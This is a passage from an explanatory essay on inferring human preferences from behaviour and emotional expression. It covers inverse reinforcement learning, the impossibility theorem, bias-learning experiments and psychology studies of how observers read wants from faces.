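Long-term plans are easy to misread because the goal is rarely visible in behaviour. A pianist may practise scales for 99 days to play one concert. A model in which the pianist loves scales predicts behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the concert but contains small errors about how people prepare may well be less accurate, so a learner that selects models by their accuracy would choose the one with the wrong goal.

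Delay causes a related problem. Suppose a tedious form is due in nine days, and waiting makes filling it in slightly less worthwhile. A perfectly rational person would fill it in at once or never. An observer who assumes rationality therefore grows more confident with each day the form is left undone that the person does not care about it, though many people who care a great deal would leave it until the last evening.

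A natural response is to infer beliefs along with goals. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes earlier methods that do this for beliefs about the effects of actions, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach to what people pay attention to. This inference has limits even when an agent always makes the best choice given its beliefs and goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* gives the example of a medical system that has learned the exact effect of two treatments on a disease and on blood pressure. Its patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two sets of beliefs about how blood pressure and the disease interact would explain everything the system has done so far, but they favour different treatments once patients take the new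 drug.

### Experiments with assumed and learned biases

Evans and colleagues showed with their diner example that adding temptation to the planner could change the inferred preference. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a larger simulation study, used many models of bias from psychology. According to Skalse, it confirmed that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but also that the error shrinks as the model improves. This is some evidence that the worst cases in the theorems are not typical.

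The study also found that a known bias can help the observer. In one example, a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so their behavior doesn't show which one is. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, but the observer can learn from this only if it already knows that the person is an optimist. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports a similar advantage for decisions made under uncertainty. Doctors who are certain of a diagnosis will all prescribe the same treatment, but their choices in doubtful cases show how they weigh a missed illness against an unnecessary drug. The paper proves that an observer can identify this trade-off exactly, even for people who do not decide optimally.

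Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn the bias instead. They chose their assumptions to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This does not exclude the reversed planner, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks.

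The tests used simulated people in grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. Six kinds of person took part:

- an optimal planner
- a naïve planner, who gives in to nearby temptations without foreseeing them
- a sophisticated planner, who takes a detour to avoid them
- a short-sighted planner
- an overconfident planner, who underestimates the chance of slipping
- an underconfident planner

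Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The learner was a neural network built to imitate a standard planning calculation, and it was given 8,000 demonstrations. When some of the rewards were provided, it used 7,000 demonstrations to learn the planner and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. When none were provided, it first learned to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

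The table gives the reward earned by acting on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The results in the last column come from an exact calculation, used instead of the network, that treats the person as nearly optimal.

| Simulated person | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
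| Optimal | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 98 |
| Naïve | 86 | 74 | 91 | 88 | 96 |
| Boltzmann | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| Naïve, with noise | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 | 48 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7 | 84 | 79 | 86 | 9 |
| Average of all twelve | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 72 |

Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one, but concluded that the loss from using an imprecise network was much larger than the benefit. Their figures support this for people who act without noise, where an exact calculation based on a slightly wrong model obtained 96 to 98% of the maximum reward in most cases. For noisy people, the same calculation could fail almost completely, and the learned planner did far better. A wrong assumption about noise did much more damage here than a wrong assumption about temptation, because the observer mistook random slips for deliberate choices.

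One version of the experiment comes close to demonstrating the impossibility theorem. Without the initial training on an optimal planner, joint learning earned 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet in grids with the walls moved, it predicted people's actions better than the version with that training did. For example, it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal planner's actions, compared with 64%. The network had learned an accurate model of behaviour that contained a useless reward function. The initial training led to a more useful reward function because it built in the assumption that people are roughly good at getting what they want.

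These experiments used simple simulations and made the strong assumption that people plan the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may have different biases in different kinds of task.

### People who are still learning

More recent work has moved from naming particular biases to making weaker assumptions about how people fall short. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. One version assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. The robot can then do well by recommending whatever the person chose last. If the person's total regret after $T$ choices is at most $F(T)$, the robot's is at most $1 + F(T)$. For example, if a viewer's total regret over 10,000 films is at most 100, the robot's is at most 101, or about 0.01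 per film.

The robot can't learn much more than this. A viewer who settles on thrillers stops revealing how much they prefer them to comedies, and the paper proves that no method can reliably recover the sizes of the rewards. Under the stronger assumption that the viewer's choices approach the Boltzmann rule, the occasional comedies remain informative, and a robot that tracks how often the viewer picks each kind can recover the rewards if it knows $\beta$ and the rewards' total. A robot that has to weigh a film against an early night needs to know the sizes of the rewards, and it can learn them only by assuming more about how the viewer chooses.

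### People who never become optimal

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a detailed planner altogether. For each demonstrator $k$, the observer declares a number $\epsilon^k$, the most that this person's behaviour falls short of the best. It then keeps every reward function under which nobody falls short by more than their declared amount:

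$$\mathcal{R} = \bigcap_{k} \big\{ R : \max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi} - V_R^{\pi_k} \le \epsilon^k \big\}$$

Here $V$ is the average reward per step (with later steps discounted), and the rewards of all actions in all states add up to 1.

Suppose there are three drinks, and one person always has coffee while another always has tea. If the observer assumes that each person loses at most 0.1 in reward compared with having the best drink, the rewards of coffee and tea cannot differ by more than 0.1. Each new demonstrator can narrow the set of possible rewards but cannot widen it. Kim and colleagues prove that this set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if nobody's behaviour is near optimal, as long as the demonstrators' mistakes are varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards. They also construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method and a method that ranks demonstrators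 both still have substantial error.

The guarantee holds only if each declared number is at least as large as that person's actual loss. If coffee is really worth 0.8 and tea 0.1, the tea drinker loses 0.7, and declaring 0.1 excludes the true reward function. Declaring large numbers for everyone is safe, but the observer then learns little. The method also assumes that all the demonstrators have the same reward function and differ only in how well they pursue it, so it would treat an ordinary difference in taste as a difference in skill. And the set always contains the reward function that values everything equally, so the method can't rule out the zero-reward explanation. Choosing these numbers takes less psychology than choosing a planner, but it still requires judging how badly each person does by their own standards.

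### Testing for a bias by intervening

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an AI system can find out that a user is biased. Their user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds with an unknown probability $\mu$, and learns from the results. A biased user sees a success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$. To this user, the option seems to succeed with probability

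$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

Suppose a cook is choosing between two recipes that turn out well 80% and 50% of the time. If the cook has $u = 0.2$ and $v = 0.9$, and so usually mistakes good results for bad ones and bad for good, the recipes will seem to succeed 34% and 55% of the time, and the cook will come to favour the worse one. A cook who judges results correctly, but whose recipes actually succeed 34% and 55% of the time, would behave exactly the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which cook it is watching, however long it watches.

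Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is easier to detect by experiment. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user who is confident enough and biased enough keeps choosing it. With enough failures, the observer can tell the two apart with any desired reliability. Whether passive observation could do the same is still an open question.

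The test does not detect every bias. A user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success will react to the planned failures as an unbiased user would. The test also harms the user by deliberately spoiling their dinners. More fundamentally, the observer starts with a description of both kinds of user. The experiment can show which description fits, but the observer has already decided which one to call biased.

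### Borrowing human judgements

People can often say whether an action was a mistake, which behaviour alone doesn't show, so a designer might ask them. If enough people labelled the coffee drinker's evening cup a mistake and the morning cup a preference, a robot could learn to predict such labels and use them to choose between planner-reward pairs. Telling a learner the rewards in some tasks does much the same thing, because it labels every departure from the best action as a mistake. Shah and colleagues did this with simulated people, and the Minecraft researchers did something similar by giving real players a blueprint.

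Two people may agree about everything the coffee drinker does but disagree about whether the evening cup is a good idea, because one cares more about sleep and the other about small comforts. Observing the coffee drinker for longer would not settle this. Labelling is also behaviour, so the labels reflect the labellers' own biases as well as the coffee drinker's. AI companies already rely on such judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's choices between answers. Biechy and colleagues point out that researchers often treat raters' systematic biases as flaws in the data that better collection could fix. But research cited in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* suggests that people sometimes form their preferences while answering the question, in which case better collection may not be enough.

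Language models are a cheaper source of the same judgements. Human writing is full of remarks about who was foolish, weak-willed or well advised, and a model trained on it can apply the usual standards to cases that no one has labelled. This is probably the most practical way to get the long list of normative assumptions that Gorman and Armstrong thought too complex to write by hand. The standards still come from the people who wrote the text, rated the model's answers and worded the question. Language models also tend to mirror their users' assumptions, which Biechy and colleagues fear can reinforce confirmation bias. For example, if someone insists that the evening cup is a treat, the model may agree and the robot may keep pouring it.

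A good test of whether a language model can tell a bias from a preference would keep the behaviour the same and vary the circumstances, as Armstrong did with his random number and his rude vendor. The test would have to be scored against human judgements, so a high score would show that the model agrees with a particular group of people about what counts as a mistake. That agreement may be enough for a household robot if its owner belongs to the group or can overrule the robot.

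## Whether evidence about feelings escapes the impossibility theorem

A small calculation with invented probabilities can illustrate what we would have to assume to prove that a person's feelings identify what they want.

A robot sees somebody choose coffee over tea every day and considers two explanations. The person may be a rational coffee-lover, who picks the drink they like better, or an anti-rational tea-lover, who picks the drink they like less. Both explanations predict the same choices, so a robot that starts with even odds will still have even odds no matter how many choices it observes.

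### When the robot knows what a smile means

Suppose the robot can also see the person's face, and assumes that people smile with probability 0.8 after getting what they want and 0.2 after getting something else. If the person smiles after a cup of coffee, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{coffee-lover} \mid \text{smile}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Each smile multiplies the odds by four. From even odds, three smiles make them 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.985, and ten make them more than a million to one. A preference for simple explanations could not shift the odds this way.

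The figures 0.8 and 0.2 make up an expression map, the assumed link between how well an outcome suits a person and the signs of feeling they show. The robot did not learn this map by watching the person.

### When the robot does not know what a smile means

A more cautious robot allows for the possibility that it has the map backwards. It gives probability $q$ to the ordinary map and $1-q$ to a reversed one, in which people smile with probability 0.8 after getting what they do not want and 0.2 after getting what they do. It now has four explanations to consider:

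| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a smile after coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee-lover, ordinary smile | $q/2$ | 0.8 |
| Coffee-lover, reversed smile | $(1-q)/2$ | 0.2 |
| Tea-lover, ordinary smile | $q/2$ | 0.2 |
| Tea-lover, reversed smile | $(1-q)/2$ | 0.8 |

Let $m$ be the number of cups of coffee that bring a smile minus the number that do not. Adding up the explanations in which the person loves coffee gives

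$$P(\text{coffee-lover} \mid m) = \frac{q \cdot 4^m + (1-q)}{4^m + 1}$$

As $m$ grows, this probability approaches $q$ but never exceeds it. If $q$ is 0.9, one smile raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.74, three raise it to about 0.89, and a million raise it only to 0.9. If $q$ is 0.5, the robot learns nothing about which drink the person likes.

The smiles rule out two of the four explanations, but they cannot distinguish the coffee-lover with an ordinary smile from the tea-lover with a reversed one, because both smile after 80% of their coffees. Serving tea would not help, since both would smile after 20% of their teas.

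The calculation also assumes that people who choose backwards are no more likely than others to smile backwards. If the robot believes that people who choose backwards always smile backwards, and that rational people never do, it stays at even odds no matter how many smiles it sees. A preference for simplicity pushes the robot towards this belief, because "everything about this person is reversed" is a shorter description than "their choices are reversed but their smiles are not". Simplicity could help in Armstrong's example of the sword and the iPhone only because Armstrong had already assumed that expressions of regret are true.

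### Why a smile counts as behaviour

The limit of $q$ is a case of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The policy their observer knows covers everything the person does, including smiling at a cup of coffee. If "drink coffee and smile" is one action and "drink coffee with a straight face" is another, a planner that returns the observed policy for every reward function reproduces the smiling as well as the drinking.

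A reader of Armstrong's post *Figuring out what Alice wants* made a similar point about any attempt to use more data to learn which of a person's actions are mistakes. The data would probably be part of the person's full policy, all of which the observer in the theorem can already see.

One might object that a blush or a racing heart is not an action, because the person does not choose it. But the proof needs only a small extension to cover involuntary signs. Let $\sigma$ be a complete record of the signs a person shows in each situation, and let $e$ be the expression map that produces these signs from a reward function. For any reward function $R$, take a planner $p$ that always returns the person's policy $\pi$ and a map $e$ that always returns $\sigma$. Then

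$$p(R) = \pi \quad\text{and}\quad e(R) = \sigma$$

so every reward function fits everything the robot can see, blushes included. The reversed explanation survives too. Define $-e$ by $(-e)(R) = e(-R)$, just as for planners. If $p$, $R$ and $e$ fit the evidence, so do $-p$, $-R$ and $-e$, which describe the tea-lover who smiles at coffee.

The theorem stops applying only if the robot fixes or at least restricts $e$ before it sees the evidence. Doing so is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

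### What a fixed expression map rules out

A fixed map can do a great deal. Take the coffee drinker who enjoys the morning cup but would be better off with tea in the evening. Suppose that the kitchen sometimes runs out of coffee, so that they get tea, and that they smile 80% of the time after the drink that suits them better and 20% of the time after the other. The sensible explanation and the three degenerate ones then predict different smiles:

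| Explanation | Morning coffee | Morning tea | Evening coffee | Evening tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Greedy (wants whatever they do) | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Reversed (wants the opposite) | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Zero-reward (wants nothing) | same rate | same rate | same rate | same rate |

With enough cups, the robot can tell all four apart. It can even rule out the zero-reward pair, which Kim and colleagues' method for imperfect demonstrators could not do. Someone who wants nothing has no reason to smile more at one drink than at another. But the robot must see the person with both drinks. If the kitchen never ran out of coffee, a person who wants nothing could look much like one who is always pleased.

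Without a planner, the robot can work out from the person's face which drink suits them, compare that with what they choose, and conclude that they choose well in the morning and badly in the evening.

Several things are still unknown. The first is the relative size of the rewards, which matters even though their overall scale does not. In the sensible explanation, getting the morning drink right is worth 1 and getting the evening drink right is worth ½. A robot with time to make only one drink should therefore make the morning one, but the smiles in the table do not show this. A graded map, in which better outcomes bring broader smiles, would show it if the robot knew how much smiles broaden as outcomes improve.

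The robot also gets no evidence about outcomes that the person never feels, such as a drink they have not tried or a broken promise they never discover. This gap also affects ordinary choices. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, consider someone who always picks the same option from a pair. An observer could measure how happy they are when only the other option is available, but not how happy they would be if they chose it over their usual one. The coffee drinker may smile at evening tea because there was no coffee to resist, but the same tea might have felt like a sacrifice if they had picked it over coffee.

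Feelings can also conflict. A person may smile at the evening coffee at eight and groan about it at three in the morning. Even a robot that knows exactly what each sign means must still decide how to weigh the smile against the groan to know which drink it should serve.

### What economists learn from feelings and response times

Economists have their own impossibility result, which holds even when people are perfectly rational. Kőszegi and Rabin show that choices can never reveal which situations make people better off, because a person's happiness may depend on the options they had as well as the one they took. Someone who always shares their money when they can may enjoy giving. Or they may give only to avoid guilt, and would have been happier without the chance to share. If researchers could measure happiness, they could compare how such people feel with and without the option to share,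 so evidence about feelings can add information even when the planner is known.

Evidence about feelings requires its own assumptions. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin observe that psychologists who study smiles, neuroscientists who study brain scans, economists who study happiness surveys and theorists who rely on introspection all go beyond what choices and rationality imply. They think the useful question is how researchers select these further assumptions and how valid those assumptions are.

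Economists have worked out in detail what response times can reveal, and their results show how much depends on such an assumption. Suppose a person's tastes vary from day to day, so that coffee is better for them by 1 on 60% of days and tea is better by 2 on the other 40%. They choose coffee more often, although tea is better by 0.2 on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from the known result that choice frequencies reveal no preference unless the analyst assumes something about how tastes vary.

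They show that response times can often take the place of that assumption. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other, a regularity that psychologists call the chronometric effect. Let $p_x$ be the share of choices that go to option $x$, and $F_x(t)$ the fraction of those choices that the person makes within time $t$. Then $x$ is at least as good as $y$ on average if, for every $t$,

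$$p_y F_y(t) \le p_x F_x(t)$$

This means that by any given time, the person has chosen $x$ at least as often as $y$. Suppose the drinker takes one second when the difference is 1 and half a second when it is 2. After half a second, 40% of all choices have gone to tea and none to coffee, so the condition fails and the analyst avoids concluding that coffee is better. If the tea choices had been the slow ones, the condition would have held and revealed a preference for coffee. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that the condition settled slightly more than 60% of the variable choices in data from an earlier experiment.

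The result requires no assumption about the pattern of variation, but it assumes that people take whichever option is better for them at that moment. Response times depend on how much the options differ in value, not on which one is better. An anti-rational drinker with the opposite tastes would therefore make the same choices at the same speeds as a rational drinker, and the analyst would infer the opposite of the anti-rational drinker's preference.

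Benkert and colleagues work out what an analyst can learn under various assumptions about the link between speed and strength of preference. The data identify only a combination of the two, so the analyst has to assume more about the link to learn more about the preferences:

| Assumption about the link | What response times can reveal |
|---|---|
| The analyst knows it exactly | how preferences are distributed in full |
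| It is the same for both options | in many cases, which option is better on average |
| It is the same in two different choice problems | which problem has the higher median preference |
| Stronger preferences bring faster choices | only general features, such as whether the distribution has gaps |

A smile raises the same difficulty, since a person who smiles often may be getting what they want or just smile easily. Benkert and colleagues correct for differences in general speed by dividing each response time by the time the same person takes to answer a simple question about themselves. A robot could similarly correct for general cheerfulness, but this would not detect a reversed smile.

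Benkert and colleagues also use response times to separate a bias from a preference. If one form has an option already ticked and a second form has the other option ticked, each may push some people towards its ticked option. Researchers cannot tell from the choices on either form how many people truly prefer each option. They can tell from response times, provided that the two forms push an indifferent person equally hard in opposite directions and that this person decides equally fast on both. Benkert and colleagues tested the method on an experiment that included a neutral version, and its prediction was very accurate. This is encouraging for identifying a planner's biases, though the test relies on the judgement that choices on the neutral version reflect what people really want.

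Interpreting reported happiness also requires a map from how people feel to the answers they give. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2019) found that in nine prominent areas of happiness research, plausible changes to this map reversed the standard results. Its tests also consistently rejected the assumption that everyone uses the same map. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, proposed using response times as a remedy, after confirming in an online survey that people answer faster when they feel more strongly. Benkert and colleagues applied their method to these data to test whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer. They could not reject this hypothesis and clearly rejected the opposite. A second sign of feeling, such as response time, can therefore help interpret reported happiness, but the analyst then has to assume something about that second sign.

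### Looking inside the agent

An observer might avoid the theorem by studying how a person produces their behaviour, because different mechanisms can lead to the same policy. For example, Alice may call in a poker game because she wants money and expects to win, or because she wants Bob and expects to lose.

According to Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants*, we can tell whether Alice wants love or money by watching her in other situations only because people already interpret one another in very specific ways. We might watch how she reacts when Bob flirts with her, for example, or when she sees his cards. But there could be an Alice who wants love and acts in every situation exactly like an Alice who wants money. She would be a strange human being, but her behaviour would not reveal what she wants.

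Her thought process might. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong writes it as a program that combines two estimates of her chance of winning:

$$P = a\,h_1(\text{cards}) + (1-a)\,h_2(\text{Bob's behaviour})$$

The number $a$ sets how much weight she gives to the cards. In this hand, the cards suggest that she will win and Bob's confidence suggests that she will lose. She calls if $P$ is above ½ in one version of the program, and if it is below ½ in the other:

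| Rule for calling | Relies on the cards ($a = 1$) | Relies on Bob ($a = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ above ½, so she seems to want to win | calls | folds |
| $P$ below ½, so she seems to want to lose | folds | calls |

Someone who could read the program would conclude that the two Alices who call want opposite things, but only by assuming what $h_2$ represents. Perhaps Alice thinks that Bob is bluffing, so the number she computes from his confidence represents that he has poor cards. The Alice in the top right of the table would then be folding to avoid winning his money rather than to avoid losing her own.

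Armstrong suggests two kinds of evidence that would support the original reading. The estimate might become more accurate with experience, rising or falling in the right direction once Bob has shown his cards. Or it might also rise when Alice's cards are better.

How someone learns does not always reveal what they want. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" as a clue to "dolphin", and Alice picks "New York", perhaps because it is on the coast. If her picture of how Bob connects words gets worse with every round, she may be a poor learner who wants to win, or a good learner who wants to lose. Armstrong thinks evidence from the rest of her mind could settle this. If the faulty picture belongs to a larger model of Bob, which becomes active whenever she sees or thinks about him, it is more natural to conclude that she is trying to understand him and failing.

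A related post, *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does, white-box knowledge covers the parts that produce this behaviour, and structured white-box knowledge also covers what each part is for. Simplicity helps an observer infer the parts from the behaviour, but not label them. For example, the observer could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences". It could also define the part that selects actions so broadly that it includes nearly the whole mind, which recreates the zero-reward pair.

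To exclude such labellings, the observer has to assume more about preferences, for instance that they change more slowly than beliefs. The post also gives the familiar link between a red face and anger as an example. Somebody has to supply these assumptions explicitly, because observation can reveal at most how the parts work. An observer with a perfect map of the brain might therefore also need an expression map.

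Two readers of that post questioned the search for a part that holds preferences. One wondered whether observers might instead infer preferences from many parts of an agent. The other expected the division between preferences and the rest of the agent to emerge naturally because it is useful. For example, when hockey teams change ends for the second period, someone who knows which goal each team wants to score in can predict how its play will change. Armstrong agreed that this was worth investigating. But even if a machine finds it useful to assume that each team wants to score, teams that want to concede and are bad at it would make the same moves, and that description is hardly longer.

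Affect becomes relevant again in the discussion below *Figuring out what Alice wants*, where Armstrong suggests that people build mental models of situations and label some outcomes as better or worse. These labels might be what a scientist should look for in the brain. Armstrong claims that looking inside the brain gets around the impossibility result, but acknowledges the normative assumption that the labels match what the person really wants.

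The critic in that discussion replied that the scientist would also need to know which models and labels belong to the person. Someone who imagines a rival enjoying a victory over them has a model of the rival in their head, including the rival's labels. The critic predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to do this within ten years, but still called it the most promising approach to learning people's values. The labels would also raise the same problem as smiles. If a scanner finds a strong signal whenever somebody thinks of coffee, the scientist must already know whether that signal marks something good or bad.

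### Why the new assumption may be easier to defend

Evidence about feelings does not escape the theorem. Using it replaces an assumption about how people turn wants into choices with one about how people feel when they get what they want, and how they show that feeling. This can still be a considerable improvement, because a designer can check the new assumption in cases where hardly anyone disputes what people want.

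Kőszegi and Rabin use this strategy to study mistakes about chance. They imagine a person choosing between two bets on a fair coin. The first pays \$85 on heads and \$120 on tails, and the second pays \$120 on heads and \$90 on tails. After three heads in a row, the person takes the first bet, although it pays less on average. After three tails, they similarly accept a lower average payoff for a bet that pays more on heads. When they have seen no flips, they take whichever bet pays more on average. Assuming that they value money equally whichever way the coin lands, these choices reveal the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one side makes the other more likely on the next flip.

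An observer who knows about this mistake can interpret choices where the person's wants are less obvious. Suppose that after three heads the person turns down a bet that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and instead takes one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. Since they expect tails, they are in effect choosing four oranges over five apples. They must therefore like oranges better, even though the bet they chose serves that preference poorly.

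A robot could calibrate smiles in the same way. Suppose the coffee drinker often loses their keys and smiles when they turn up, and the robot gives probability $r$ to their wanting the keys back. After many such smiles, its confidence in the ordinary map rises from $q$ to

$$q' = \frac{qr}{qr + (1-q)(1-r)}$$

If $q$ is 0.9 and $r$ is 0.99, $q'$ is about 0.999, which is the new limit on how sure the robot can be that the person loves coffee. If $r$ were ½, the robot would learn nothing from the smiles over the keys, so it still needs an assumption about what somebody wants. But "people want their lost keys back" is much easier to accept than "this person chooses the drink they like better", which was the assumption in doubt.

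Calibration works only if the map carries over between settings. A person may smile sincerely at their keys and politely at a cup of coffee a friend has made. Designers could instead train the robot on faces people have labelled "pleased" or "displeased", but they would have to trust the labellers.

A workable map would also be more useful than knowledge of any one person's wants because, as Armstrong points out, whoever learns how people read one another can use it to learn anyone's values. The critic replied that extracting these shared assumptions is no easier than learning a person's wants directly, because both are equally unidentifiable. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier but did not think the problem was unsolvable. A reusable map would not have to be defended separately for each person, but any error in it would affect everyone it was applied to.

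The expression map combines two claims that need different kinds of support. The first, that people tend to smile when they are pleased, is factual, and researchers can test it. The second, that people want the outcomes that please them, is partly normative. The keys example does little to test the second claim, because almost everyone who is pleased to find their keys also wanted to find them. The coffee drinker, however, may be delighted by the evening cup and still wish they had gone without it, so the robot could not infer from its success with the keys whether to serve the coffee.

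## How accurately wants can be read from emotional expression

A robot that treats smiles as evidence of what people want needs a reliable way to interpret expressions. Psychologists have found that observers draw much the same conclusions from the same face. A robot can rely on those conclusions only if they are correct, and there is far less evidence on whether they are.

### How people reason about feelings

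In *Affective cognition*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) asked 100 people to watch cartoon characters spin a wheel for money. Each wheel had three prizes, such as \$25, \$60 and \$100, and participants rated how strongly the character felt each of eight emotions after the spin. The researchers tested seven features of the result that might explain the ratings, and three did: the amount won, how far it was above or below the wheel's average payout, and the size of that gap in either direction. Participants expected a character who won \$60 to be happier if the wheel paid \$40 on average than if it paid \$80. They also expected falling short of the average to affect the character's feelings more than beating it by the same amount.

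In a second experiment, another 122 people saw the character's emotions on a set of sliders, but not where the wheel had stopped, and judged how likely each prize was. Ong and colleagues predicted these judgements by applying Bayes' theorem to the ratings from the first experiment. The correlation between predictions and judgements was 0.81, close to the 0.90 correlation between the judgements of two halves of the participants.

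In a third experiment, 465 people saw the prize, the character's face, or both. If $e$ is the emotion, $o$ the outcome and $f$ the face, an ideal observer would combine the two clues like this:

$$P(e \mid o,f) \;\propto\; \frac{P(e \mid o)\,P(e \mid f)}{P(e)}$$

If happiness and unhappiness are equally likely at first, and the prize alone suggests an 80% chance of happiness while the face alone suggests 30%, the two together suggest about 63%. Combining the clues this way predicted people's ratings better (a correlation of 0.81) than using the face alone (0.73) or the prize alone (0.69). Observers gave more weight to whichever clue was clearer and did not always trust the face.

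All three experiments assumed that the characters wanted more money. *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2017) treated the want as unknown. Participants read about Grace, who hears that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and believes either that he was on that plane or that he was on a safe one. Participants learned what had happened to John, saw a photograph of Grace's reaction, and rated each of the four combinations of want and belief.

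The 52 participants could tell what Grace wanted in all eight versions of the story, but they also identified her belief in only two of them. A smile at the news suggests that she wanted the outcome, not that she expected it. Another 57 people also saw her face as she anticipated the outcome, and they rated the right combination of belief and desire highest in every version. If her smile turned into a frown, they could infer that she had expected something else. *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* (Wu and Schulz, 2017) found a similar difficulty with beliefs among 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression stayed the same before and after the outcome, the children worked out what she wanted but not consistently what she had believed.

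Wu and colleagues model these inferences with a formula that keeps the assumptions about expressions separate from the assumptions about choices. Let $B$ and $D$ be Grace's belief and desire, $A$ her action, $O$ the outcome, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ her reactions before and after she learns the outcome. Then

$$P(B,D \mid A,O,R_0,R_1) \propto P(R_1 \mid B,D,A,O)\; P(R_0 \mid B,D,A)\; P(A \mid B,D)\; P(B,D)$$

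The two reaction terms are the expression map. The planner, $P(A \mid B,D)$, encodes the assumption that people act to get what they want, given what they believe. Grace does nothing in the plane story, so the planner drops out and observers have to rely on the expression map alone.

In two further experiments, Grace brings about the outcome herself, using something she believes to be either poison or sugar. Observers still recovered her desires. But Wu and colleagues report that observers misjudged her beliefs, even after seeing both reactions, when her action was improbable given her state of mind, for example when she wants John to live but uses what she believes is poison. Observers apparently found it easier to revise her belief than to accept that she had acted against her own wants. This suggests that people interpret faces and actions together, using each to correct their reading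 of the other.

### How an appraisal model predicts emotions

Appraisal theories hold that emotions arise from appraisals, which are judgements of how an event bears on one's goals, such as whether it was wanted, expected or avoidable. This would explain why the same event can delight one person and upset another. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a model of how observers predict other people's emotions.

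The study used a British game show in which two players, called Arthur and Bella in its example, secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model predicts Arthur's emotions in three steps.

In the first step, the model infers what Arthur wants from his choice. Leaving out some details, the value to Arthur of choosing $a$ is

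$$U(a) = \sum_{b} P(b)\,\big[\,w_m\, m(a,b) - w_g\, g(a,b) - w_l\, l(a,b)\,\big]$$

where $P(b)$ is the probability he gives to Bella's choosing $b$, $m$ is the money he receives, $g$ is how much more he gets than she does, and $l$ is how much less. The weights $w$ measure how much he cares about money, about not taking advantage and about not losing out. The full model also includes how he wants the audience to see him, and reduces the effect of very large sums.

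Suppose the pot is \$100,000, Arthur thinks Bella will split with probability 0.7, and his weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.1. In units of \$10,000, splitting is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−1) = 3.2 to him. Stealing is worth 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4, because he dislikes leaving Bella with nothing. The model assumes Arthur follows the Boltzmann rule, so at $\beta = 1$ he splits about 86% of the time. An observer who sees him split can use the rule in reverse to infer that he probably cares about fairness and expects Bella to split too.

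In the second step, the model compares the result with what Arthur wanted and expected:

| Appraisal, if Arthur splits | Bella splits | Bella steals |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the outcome to him | 5 | −1 |
| Compared with what he expected | 1.8 better | 4.2 worse |
| Compared with the other choice by Bella | 6 better | 6 worse |
| Compared with the other choice by him | 3 better | 1 worse |
| Emotions that observers predict | joy, relief, gratitude | disappointment, envy, contempt |

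The full model has 19 such appraisals and weights the comparisons with other choices by how likely those choices were. In the third step, it uses the appraisals to predict 20 emotions, with weights learned from people's predictions. For example, predicted gratitude rises when Bella could have stopped Arthur from winning but did not.

Houlihan and colleagues learned these weights from 554 people, who saw a player's photograph, the size of the pot and both choices, and predicted the player's emotions. They tested the model on the predictions of another 1,512 people. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored 0.854. A version that ignored what the player's choice revealed about his wants scored 0.762, and a version in which players cared only about money scored 0.663. When predicting emotions, observers evidently consider why the player made the choice as well as the outcome.

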